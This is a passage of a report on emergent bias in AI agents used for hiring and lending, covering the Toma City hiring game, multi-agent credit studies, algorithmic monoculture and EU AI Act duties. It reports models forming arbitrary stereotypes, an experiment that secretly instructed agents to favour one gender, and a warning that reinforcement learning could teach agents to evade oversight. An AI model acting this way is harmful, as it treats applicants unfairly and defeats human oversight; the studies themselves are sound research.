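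This is selective feedback again, but here the error doesn't hurt the employer, because all applicants are equally good and any way of filling the 40 jobs produces about 36 good hires. A manager who watched only the success rate would see no problem, and the model gets no feedback showing that it is wrong about Aimas.

The pattern can form even without an early failure. If a model sticks with whatever worked, the first village to succeed at each type of job gets the later ones. With a 90% success rate, the chance that the first hires for all four types succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a high success rate encourages early commitment. When Wu and colleagues cut the rate to 10%, GPT-4o's choices came close to random, probably because repeated failures led it to keep trying other villages.

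They then made the success rates more realistic by setting each one to the model's estimate of the share of the population that could do the job. These estimates ranged from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o's score rose again, to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

### People do it too

The game comes from psychology. In 2022, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths proposed that stereotypes can arise merely from choosing among groups to get the best results over time. When a first encounter goes well enough, people have little reason to try other groups, so they never discover that those groups are just as good. The psychologists showed this in mathematical models of choice and in two online experiments with 2,404 participants. A later study turned the idea into the Toma City game and found that players kept their false impressions afterwards, rating some villages as more competent or caring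 than others.

These results arose because the players explored too little. Dislike of outsiders and loyalty to one's own group cannot explain them, because the players belonged to none of the villages.

Language models have the same weakness. In this game, newer and larger models stratified more in every model family that Wu and colleagues tested. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The older model therefore scored about 0.22 or less, roughly the same as random choice. It may have looked fair only because it made little use of the results. The published version of the paper, as quoted in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), gives a similar explanation: "better models draw more precise inferences about past outcomes".

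The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Asking an ordinary model to reason before answering usually lowered its score slightly, but the change was often too small to rule out chance. But o3, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest score.

All the models in the table are now old. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that newer models were more prone to stereotyping than their predecessors.

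### Why cleaner training data would not prevent it

Developers usually try to reduce bias by finding and removing stereotypes that a model has absorbed from its training data. Toma City's villages are fictional, so there were no stereotypes about them to remove. Aimas might end up as doctors in one game and janitors in the next, depending on which early hires happened to fail. Wu and colleagues measured this variation between games on a scale from 0, where a village gets the same mix of jobs in every game, to 1, where the mixes have nothing in common. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47.

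As a further check, the researchers gave models a single vacancy with no history, collecting 400 first choices for each combination of model and prompt. The stratification scores for these choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, whereas random picking would score about 0.02 over 400 choices. The paper treats the scores as evidence that the models began without any associations because they are below 0.25, but that is the score for random choice in games of 40 choices. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 0.23, when answering directly, and under the same prompt its pattern of jobs also varied least between games, at 0.30. It probably had some leanings about the invented names from the start. There is a stronger case that most of the other models learned their stereotypes during the game.

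Both sources of bias affect how the models treat real groups. Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stratified about as much as before, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52. But each group now got much the same jobs in every game, with a variation of only 0.14 to 0.30, which suggests that the models mostly followed stereotypes from their training data. Better training data might have helped with those stereotypes, but it would not have stopped the models from forming new ones where the old ones didn't apply.

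Standard bias tests miss the problem for a similar reason. The models that did best on BBQ, a set of single questions that test for known social stereotypes, tended to stratify most in the hiring game. A model can learn to answer questions about familiar groups carefully and still overgeneralize from its own results.

### What reduced it

The simplest remedy would be to make the models' choices more random by raising a setting called temperature. Raising it to 1.5 had no statistically significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's score fell to 0.91, which was still above the human average.

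Giving the model more information about each applicant worked better. Wu and colleagues tested this in a refugee version of the game, where the model assigned members of four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities. Adding each person's age lowered the stratification index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both together by 0.70. Most models came close to random choice, though the index for Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.6. Adding two irrelevant details, hair colour and the shape of a tattoo, lowered the index by only 0.42.

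These figures may overstate the gain in fairness, because the index measures only how the models sorted people by ethnicity. After a failed placement, a model could now attribute the failure to the person's age rather than ethnicity. If it then stopped sending people over 50 to Toronto, its score would improve even though it had replaced one unfounded stereotype with another.

The researchers also tried four changes to the prompt:

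- They told the model to "try to be fair" in its decisions.
- They described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness.
- They said the people of Toma City valued diversity.
- They offered a bonus for variety in hiring.

The first three helped in some cases. The bonus brought almost every model's score below the score for random choice and below that of people offered the same bonus. Gemini was the exception and remained biased.

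The bonus worked so well because it changed which choice earned the most points. It equals 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of people from that village the model has already hired for that type of job. Suppose the model has hired five Rekus for jobs like doctor or teacher, and no Wekis. A sixth Reku brings an expected 0.9 points for a good hire plus a bonus of 1/6, about 1.07 in total. A Weki brings a bonus of 1 plus the estimated chance of success, so the Weki is the better choice even if the model estimates that chance at only 10%. Once the model has hired a few Wekis, it has evidence about how well they do. The bonus works much like the one in the UCB rule, which also favours options that have been tried less often.

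An instruction to be fair does not change the points, and it leaves the model to decide what fairness means. A model that has concluded that Aimas make bad teachers can send them to collect garbage and describe this as giving people jobs that suit them. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that models act on values far more reliably when the prompt makes those values concrete and measurable.

The bonus for variety lowered the number of good hires in another version of the game, where each village was best at one type of job, because it penalised the model for making correct choices. An employer would have to know whether the groups really differed before deciding whether to use the bonus, and it usually won't know.

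The models also could not learn by themselves which village was best at each job. In one test, each village had a 90% success rate in its best type of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which village was best at a given job. They were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference.

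No method could have done well on this test, because reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes roughly 100 hires from each village in each type of job, and a 40-round game provides two or three. The models were also not invited to say that they were unsure. The result still undermines one defence of the models, that their stereotypes are a side effect of learning something useful about the applicants, because in these games they sorted people firmly but learned almost nothing.

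### Hirers who share what they learn

An employer could give its recruiters or agents more data by letting them see one another's results. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, the preprint of a study by Gao and Bai that *PNAS Nexus* published in December 2026, compared hirers working alone with hirers in networks where everyone saw everyone else's results. The hirers were AI agents, online participants, hiring professionals and simulated learners that drew the statistically correct conclusion from every result.

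Sharing results made the hirers more efficient when one option was the best. When several options were equally good, sharing amplified early chance results and made the hirers stop exploring too soon, which left them with arbitrary preferences. This happened even to the simulated learners, who made no reasoning errors. Better reasoning alone would not solve the problem, because someone who wants good hires has no reason to keep testing alternatives to an option that is working well.

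Sharing results can also shut a group out of more jobs. Suppose five towns hire teachers independently and one has a bad experience with an Aima teacher. Another Aima can still apply to the other four. If the towns share their results, all five may turn Aimas away because of the same failure. Language models may be especially prone to this. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, describes experiments in which groups of individually neutral models came to favour one word over an equally good alternative.

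Something similar already happens without learning when many employers buy the same screening software. Bommasani and colleagues found that job seekers facing one vendor's algorithms would need to apply widely to be sure a human considered them at all. If a vendor's agents also pooled their experience across employers, an accident at one firm could affect applicants at all of them.

### What models say and what agents do

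Asking an agent about its views is a poor way to find out whether it discriminates. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared language models' answers to direct questions with the decisions of agents built on the same models. GPT-4o showed significant bias in 1 of 12 cases when asked directly and in 11 of 12 when its agents made decisions.

The study is less relevant to hiring than it might seem from those numbers. The researchers gave each agent a demographic identity and compared decisions across identities, so they measured how the model portrays, say, a woman making a choice, not how it judges applicants. A model could stereotype how different people behave and still assess their loan applications evenly. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

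The hiring game gives more direct evidence of the same gap, since it involves decisions about other people. Models that answered BBQ's questions well still sorted people into jobs by village, often even after being told to be fair. So the bank would learn little by asking the loan agent about its attitude to self-employed people. It would have to give the agent a series of applications, with results after each one, and see whether its treatment of self-employed applicants changed.

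### From Toma City to real hiring

Some results suggest that the effect extends beyond one game. The models also stratified in the refugee version (an average score of 1.13) and when assigning conscripts to military branches (1.26), though neither task offered points. The effect persisted when Wu and colleagues made the models work more like agents by using ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In that setup, GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42.

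Still, Toma City differs from real hiring in ways that probably exaggerate the bias. Most obviously, the game gives almost no information about applicants except their village. A real CV lists qualifications and experience, which usually distinguish candidates far more than an agent's vague theory about their group would. The refugee experiment supports this, since relevant information reduced sorting by ethnicity. An employer can also remove names and other signs of group membership, although an agent might then form the same kind of theory about a school or a postcode.

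Another difference is that agents in Toma City lose nothing by being biased. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds in which they gave out points. At first, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider and could keep none. In the typical model that showed an effect of the group label, that effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. A game in which agents have nothing to lose can therefore make a model look much more biased than it would be when something is at stake.

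But in the same paper, earlier events in the game still had a large effect even when giving left the agent worse off, at about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 models. This is closer to Toma City, where the bias also comes from history. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents in the paper had a different task, sharing out points among themselves.

Feedback on job performance is also much slower in reality. An employer may need a year to find out whether a new doctor is any good, and by then the agent could have screened thousands of people. This delay would make the agent slower to form stereotypes about job performance. But it gets other signals within days, such as whether a recruiter accepted its recommendation or a candidate replied to an email. If it learns from the recruiter's decisions, it can pick up the recruiter's prejudices in addition to forming its own by accident.

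The implications of the games' short length are less clear. The effect of 40 rounds of bad luck would fade over 40,000 applications if the agent kept trying every group, but selective feedback can preserve an early error however long the agent runs. Wu and colleagues tested nothing longer than 80 rounds, so their work doesn't show how a model behaves with a record of thousands of cases.

Employers also have controls that were missing from the game. They can have people review the agent's choices, or make it start each vacancy with no memory of earlier ones, though it would then lose anything useful it had learned. They can also test its selection rates, but, as with the pymetrics software, they would have to test each kind of position separately to find the disparity. If a model gave every doctor-like job to Rekus, every lawyer-like job to Tufas and so on, each village would get ten of the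 40 jobs. The overall selection rates would be equal, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule, even though it had chosen every Reku candidate and no one else for the doctor-like jobs.

Evidence from deployed agents is hard to find. The pymetrics study could not have detected this effect, because its models were static. The hiring game shows that language models can form a stereotype from chance results, but how often they do so in real firms is unknown.

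The loan agent may be more exposed to the problem than a recruitment agent in one respect. It waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it learns within days whether an applicant sends the missing tax return. If two applicants happen to drop out in one week, that could start the self-fulfilling cycle of notes and extra paperwork.

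## Can components that each pass a fairness check discriminate together?

A bank can split the loan agent's work among several components. For example, one agent might collect documents, another might look for fraud, and a credit model might estimate the chance of repayment. Firms commonly test such components one at a time. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue that a system can discriminate even if every component passes its own fairness test. All three work at the AI lab of Santander, a Spanish bank.

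### A penalty for short credit histories

The paper's example is a lender that is cautious about uncertain estimates. If an applicant has had few loans, the lender has little to go on, and its estimate of their creditworthiness is less precise. Each component therefore calculates

adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − *λs*

where *s* is the uncertainty of the estimates for the applicant's group and *λ* sets how heavily the component penalises uncertainty. The component approves anyone whose adjusted score reaches its threshold. To pass its fairness check, it must give the same decision to any two applicants with the same adjusted score, which it always does.

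Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, and the estimates in each group have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The penalty is 0.05 for the group with long credit histories and 0.10 for the group with short ones, and the threshold is 0.55. Applicants with long histories need an estimate of at least 0.60, which half of them have. Applicants with short histories need at least 0.65, which only 31% have. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.62, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though the component passed its own check on every decision.

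This penalty is the opposite of the UCB bonus, which favours options the lender knows little about. The penalty also tends to perpetuate itself, because people who cannot borrow have less chance to build a credit history.

The example proves less about combinations of components than the paper's title implies, and the researchers call the result "deliberately modest". A single component is enough to produce the gap, and anyone who compared its approval rates for the two groups would see it. The check is also very weak, since every rule with a fixed threshold passes it, whatever goes into the score. Even a component that subtracted 0.10 from every woman's score would pass.

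The researchers extend the example to a simulation of 200 credit components that assess two equally creditworthy groups. Estimates for the group with short histories are about twice as noisy. Over 400 steps, all the components raise their penalties in response to a shared signal about loan losses. The gap in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, about eight times the limit the researchers chose, but no component ever fails its check. In another version, a monitor tracks the overall gap. When the gap exceeds the limit, the monitor reduces the authority of a tenth of the components and applies a correction, which holds the gap at 5.2 points.

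The widening gap is more an assumption of the simulation than a finding, because De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set the penalties to rise by a small random amount at each step. The monitor also measures the true gap without delay or error, which is unrealistic. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They used simple formulas instead of language models, did not estimate what the corrections would cost a lender, and do not expect effects of the same size at real banks. They also propose a statistic for detecting drift.

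### How small gaps add up

A better argument for testing the whole system is that several small gaps can add up to a large one. In this invented example, each of the first three rows shows the share of people reaching that step who pass it.

| Step | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the paperwork | 95% | 85% | 0.89 |
| Passes the fraud check | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Gets approval from the credit model | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
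| Gets a loan, out of everyone who applied | 43% | 32% | 0.74 |

Every step passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. The bank would find the problem only by following applicants from first contact to final decision.

Components that rely on the same information can also penalise people twice for the same thing. Suppose a component's penalty is 0.02 larger for applicants with short credit histories, and the bank sets the threshold so that half of those with long histories pass. With the same spread of estimates as before, the bank approves 50% of applicants with long histories and 42% of those with short ones, a ratio of 0.84. A second component then subtracts a similar penalty from the adjusted score. If the bank lowers the threshold to keep approving half of the applicants with long histories, it approves only 34% of those with short histories. The ratio falls to 0.69,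 which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, although either component would pass if the bank used it alone.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved a related result for systems that must choose between tasks. They define a system as fair if people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. For example, two visitors who are equally qualified for a job might each open a web page with room for one advert. An employer's software bids for each visitor half the time. A grocery service bids for the first visitor 80% of the time and the second 20%, because the first buys more groceries. When it bids, it always outbids the employer. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task, but the job advert reaches the first visitor 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

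The paper shows that, trivial cases aside, any two competing tasks can produce this kind of unfairness, whatever rule decides between them. One remedy is to pick a task by lottery, then decide whether to show its advert. If each task is picked half the time, each visitor sees the job advert 25% of the time, though the page will sometimes show no advert. A bank could face the same problem if its agent offers each customer one product at a time and the credit-card component is often chosen over the loan component for certain customers.

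Testing one component can also mislead in the other direction, because components that look unfair on their own can form a fair system. In the table above, a credit model that approved 50% of group A and 62% of group B would look biased, but it would bring both groups' overall rates to 43%.

### Language models that decide together

When the components are language models that discuss a case, each can change the others' answers, so their separate results no longer determine the outcome. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) with ten models from five companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They built 20 systems of three different models each. Eight systems used 763 records to predict which customers of a German bank were high credit risks. The other twelve predicted which of 488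 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year.

The models discussed each case until they agreed or had completed five rounds. In one format they commented on each other's answers from the start, and in the other each wrote a draft before seeing the others'. The table shows the gap in income prediction accuracy between men and women, in percentage points. The last column gives one figure for each format.

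| Models in the system | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Discussion made the first system more biased than any of its members and the second less biased than any of its members. It brought the third close to the level of its least biased member. These differences are small for a sample of 488 people. Each gap has a margin of error of about seven points, and a few changed answers could account for the rise in the first row.

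Across all 20 systems, discussion usually reduced bias a little. The median fall in the accuracy gap, compared with a single member, was 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. Some other gaps shrank much more, with a median fall of 80% for the gap in the share of true high earners, or truly risky customers, that the system identified. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled.

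Madigan and colleagues also report that discussion increased bias by up to ten times. The most extreme case appears to involve Grok 4, whose predictions of high income differed in reliability by only 2.3 points between men and women. After it discussed the cases with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 25.6 points. But Claude's gap was already 27.7 points when it worked alone, so the discussion may have spread an existing bias instead of creating one. The study measured errors, not approval rates, so it does not show whether women would get fewer loans.

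Researchers can trace how bias spreads more easily if they plant it themselves. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Toma City game, did this with five newer models in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents had to predict which students in two school datasets, one for maths and one for Portuguese, would fail. The researchers secretly instructed some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, or male students in other runs.

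They measured the effect with a statistic called Favor Bias Strength:

FBS = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂)

Here *b* is a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction and *r* is the rate with it. Group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. If the instruction lowers the rate for women from 30% to 20% and raises the rate for men from 30% to 35%, FBS is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. FBS compares each group with its own rate without the instruction, so it leaves out differences that already existed.

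The largest system had three language-model agents. An explainer summarised patterns in the data, a predictor estimated each student's risk of failing, and a judge settled disagreements between the predictor and a conventional statistical model. When the predictor and the statistical model agreed, the system used the statistical model's estimate. The table gives the results for maths students when the instruction favoured women.

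| Language model | Sum of effects when one agent at a time had the instruction | Effect when all three had it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The paper concludes that systems of agents amplify bias beyond the sum of their parts, but this held for only two of the five models, and only Gemini 3's excess is clearly too large to be chance. On the Portuguese data, Gemini 3's figures were much closer, at 0.113 and 0.140.

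Adding the statistical model and the judge reduced the average effect by 74% when only the predictor had the instruction. This protection weakened when the judge had the instruction too, because the biased predictor disagreed with the statistical model more often and a biased judge decided those cases. An independent component is therefore a good safeguard only if whoever settles the disagreements does not share the bias. If all of a bank's agents read the same stored note about self-employed applicants, their errors would probably reinforce each other in a similar way.

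Wu, Jiang and colleagues studied predictions about students and introduced the bias themselves. Their results show how bias can spread between agents, but not how often it would arise in lending or hiring.

### When many firms use similar systems

A person refused by one bank can apply to another, but this helps less if the second bank's system judges people in the same way. When many firms in a market rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether monoculture leads to what it calls outcome homogenisation, where the same people get the same result everywhere.

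The pymetrics data provide the best evidence from real employers, although they concern static screening algorithms, not agents. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions got a "do not recommend" for all four. The software rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of people would have been rejected from all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, a group of only 522 people, 4% were rejected from all ten. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from all the positions they applied to than would be expected if the decisions were independent, even after accounting for each position's rejection rate.

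One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against someone at several employers. Some employers also shared a model, so a second application was certain to get the same score. In a simulation where people applied more widely, to positions that attracted similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

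For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections at different companies were close to independent. The contrast probably overstates the effect of shared software, because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

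Language models from different companies can also reject the same candidates. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. They varied one candidate's apparent race, gender and age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other. Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%.

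Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the models also came to share a bias against older candidates. After post-training, they excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates.

The exclusion rates depend heavily on the study's set-up. One candidate must lose each contest, so ten models in perfect agreement would exclude half of all candidates, while ten models choosing at random would exclude about 1%. A real applicant faces different rivals for each job and could lose one contest but win the next. The study also used short profiles and single choices, without agents or real employers. Its evidence that the models share a bias is therefore stronger than its estimate of how many people they would exclude.

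Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether monoculture shuts more people out. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs. If every employer uses the same ranking, the 90 highest-ranked people are hired and ten are left without work. Ten are still left out if every employer uses a different ranking, though they may be different people and need not be worse candidates. For example, someone whom every employer ranks second can end up without a job if each employer has a different first choice.

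Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and fix, because a single ranking determines who gets hired. They accept that monoculture is worse if every available algorithm is strongly biased against some group. A shared algorithm would then certainly exclude one group entirely, while a mixture of algorithms might leave some jobs for every group.

Their main argument depends on a fixed number of jobs, so it is weaker for lending, where the number of loans can vary. If five banks each approve half of all applicants independently, 97% of people can get a loan somewhere, but if all five use the same model, only 50% can. Some of the additional borrowers would get loans only because a bank overestimated their ability to repay, and those who then defaulted would be worse off. Still, a creditworthy person whom the shared model wrongly rejects cannot get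 a loan from any of the five banks.

### What should be tested?

Dwork and Ilvento recommend starting from the outcome that matters to the person. For a student, that may be admission to at least one college with enough financial aid to attend. Testing each college's admissions software separately would not measure this. For the plumber, it is a loan on affordable terms. The main test should therefore cover the whole workflow, from the first contact to the final offer, including people who gave up along the way. The same applies when one medical AI system passes its results to another.

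A bank still needs to test individual models, because it can't tell from a ratio of 0.74 for the whole process which step to fix. But when a vendor replaces one model, the bank needs to retest the whole process as well as the new model. The new model may interact differently with the others, as the experiments with groups of language models suggest.

Testing a larger unit can hide discrimination in broad averages, as happened with pymetrics, so each workflow needs separate results for each type of loan or job. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and even different employers. Such an audit could miss the disparities they found. Firm-wide results are a useful addition, for instance to check whether a bank's agents steer one group towards more expensive products.

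No single employer or bank can test whether applicants are being rejected across a market, because it cannot see what happened to them elsewhere. Vendors sometimes can, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. The workforce figures that large American employers already report would not be enough because they do not track individual applicants across firms. Bone and colleagues propose standard audits that would let regulators measure how closely different firms' biases match.

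A regulator would also have to choose its measure carefully. If one person has a 20% chance of approval at each of five independent lenders and another has a 10% chance, their chances of getting at least one loan are 67% and 41%. The difference between their chances grows from 10 percentage points at a single lender to 26 across all five, which makes the market look less fair, but the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.61, which makes it look fairer.

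## How do the EU AI Act's duties fit a system that changes after approval?

The EU AI Act works like product safety law. The maker of a high-risk AI system must check it against a list of requirements before selling or using it, and must monitor it afterwards. The check covers the system as it was then. If the bank's loan agent begins asking self-employed applicants for more paperwork a year later, the bank's legal position depends on whether it foresaw the change, whether the change affects any of the requirements, and whether anyone noticed it.

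The Act places most duties on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The rest fall on the deployer, the party that uses the system. A bank that builds a loan agent on a vendor's language model and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, and the vendor has separate duties for the model.

### When the duties start

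The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them.

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment because the process had several steps. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives 29 June as the date of the Council's decision. It is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

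According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were both behind schedule.

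Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption suits static models better than adaptive agents. If the bank launches its agent in November 2027 and gives it new tools two years later, the new tools would probably count as a design change. A thousand notes the agent wrote for itself might not, even if they changed its decisions just as much.

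### Does the Act cover the loan agent?

In the help-desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, European Commission officials say the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents, but they describe the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". The July amendment added "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes showing which kinds of system an outside assessor is qualified to check.

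The loan agent is high-risk because it assesses whether people are creditworthy. Nannini and colleagues put recruitment agents that screen CVs in the same class. An agent that only processed a company's invoices would not be high-risk.

A bank that splits the work among several components might argue that some of them fall outside the high-risk rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider can classify a system as not high-risk if it only prepares for an assessment and poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this judgement itself, though an authority can overrule it. CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

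The bank might claim the exemption for a component that only collects documents, but such a component can still treat people unfairly through the paperwork it requires. The Act also denies the exemption to systems that profile people, and an agent that reads bank statements to decide who must send tax returns probably profiles them.

### Which duties continue?

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
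|---|---|---|
| Data quality and checks for bias (Article 10) | Provider | During development, and again when the provider trains on new data |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider builds it in, deployer keeps the logs | Throughout use |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider designs for it, deployer supplies the people | Throughout use |
| Consistent performance and control of feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider | By design, with effect throughout the system's life |
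| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider | Once, then after each substantial modification |
| Correct use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Throughout use |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers, including lenders | Before first use, with updates |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Throughout the system's life |

Only the conformity assessment and the impact assessment are close to one-time duties, and the deployer must update the impact assessment if its contents go out of date. The Act was clearly written with changing systems in mind, but several of the continuing duties fit some kinds of adaptation much better than others.

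**Data and bias.** Article 10 covers the data providers use to train, validate and test a system. Providers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take steps to correct them. These duties suit retraining well, since the repayment records are training data, but they suit memory poorly. A note saying that self-employed applicants often drop out is text the agent reads while working, so on a narrow reading Article 10 does not apply to it.

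Checking for bias often requires sensitive data such as ethnicity. The amendment lets deployers as well as providers use such data for this purpose, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It does not require deployers to do so. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This suits a single test, but a bank that wants to repeat the test every month because its agent keeps changing would have to justify keeping the data or collect it again.

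**Logging.** A high-risk system must record events automatically, partly so that its provider can spot substantial modifications. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. But if the plumber complains two years into a three-year loan, the bank will need to know which notes the agent had read and which model it was using on the day it set the 11% rate. A log of applications and decisions alone would not show this. The legal text also requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a lender should probably keep its logs much longer than the minimum.

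Article 14, on human oversight, requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. Even if the agent doesn't, a loan officer who reviews one application at a time may miss gradual changes. The officer may catch an odd decision, but is unlikely to notice that the agent now asks one group for twice as much paperwork as it did in spring. To see that, the officer would also need figures for each group over time.

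High-risk systems must maintain consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This duty does not cover fairness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets both terms as resilience against disruptions to performance. An agent can become less fair without any such disruption. In the Toma City hiring game, for example, models sorted people from different villages into different jobs while about 90% of their hires continued to succeed.

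Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to minimise the chance that biased outputs affect later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. Selective feedback, where a bank observes repayment only on the loans it approves, seems to fit this description, but the Act does not specify how much exploratory lending a bank must do to counter it.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report risks. A bank, however, meets the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, according to *Article 26*, law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's text. Those rules, and how the bank applies them, determine whether anyone looks for unequal treatment.

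Before first using the system, lenders must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a published introduction to the Act, says the other deployers with this duty are public authorities and those that use AI to price insurance. A private employer using an AI recruitment agent would therefore not need to do one.

Post-market monitoring is the duty that best fits an adaptive agent. Providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* sets out. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn, and says it should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Banks can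 build it into their existing monitoring systems if the protection is equivalent, according to the guide *Article 72 post market monitoring by providers*.

### When does a change require a new assessment?

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it is marketed. Providers of credit and hiring systems carry out this assessment themselves, without a notified body (an approved outside assessor), so the bank decides whether its own agent passes. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that the Commission can change this rule, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked.

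The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change planned in the initial assessment is therefore not a substantial modification.

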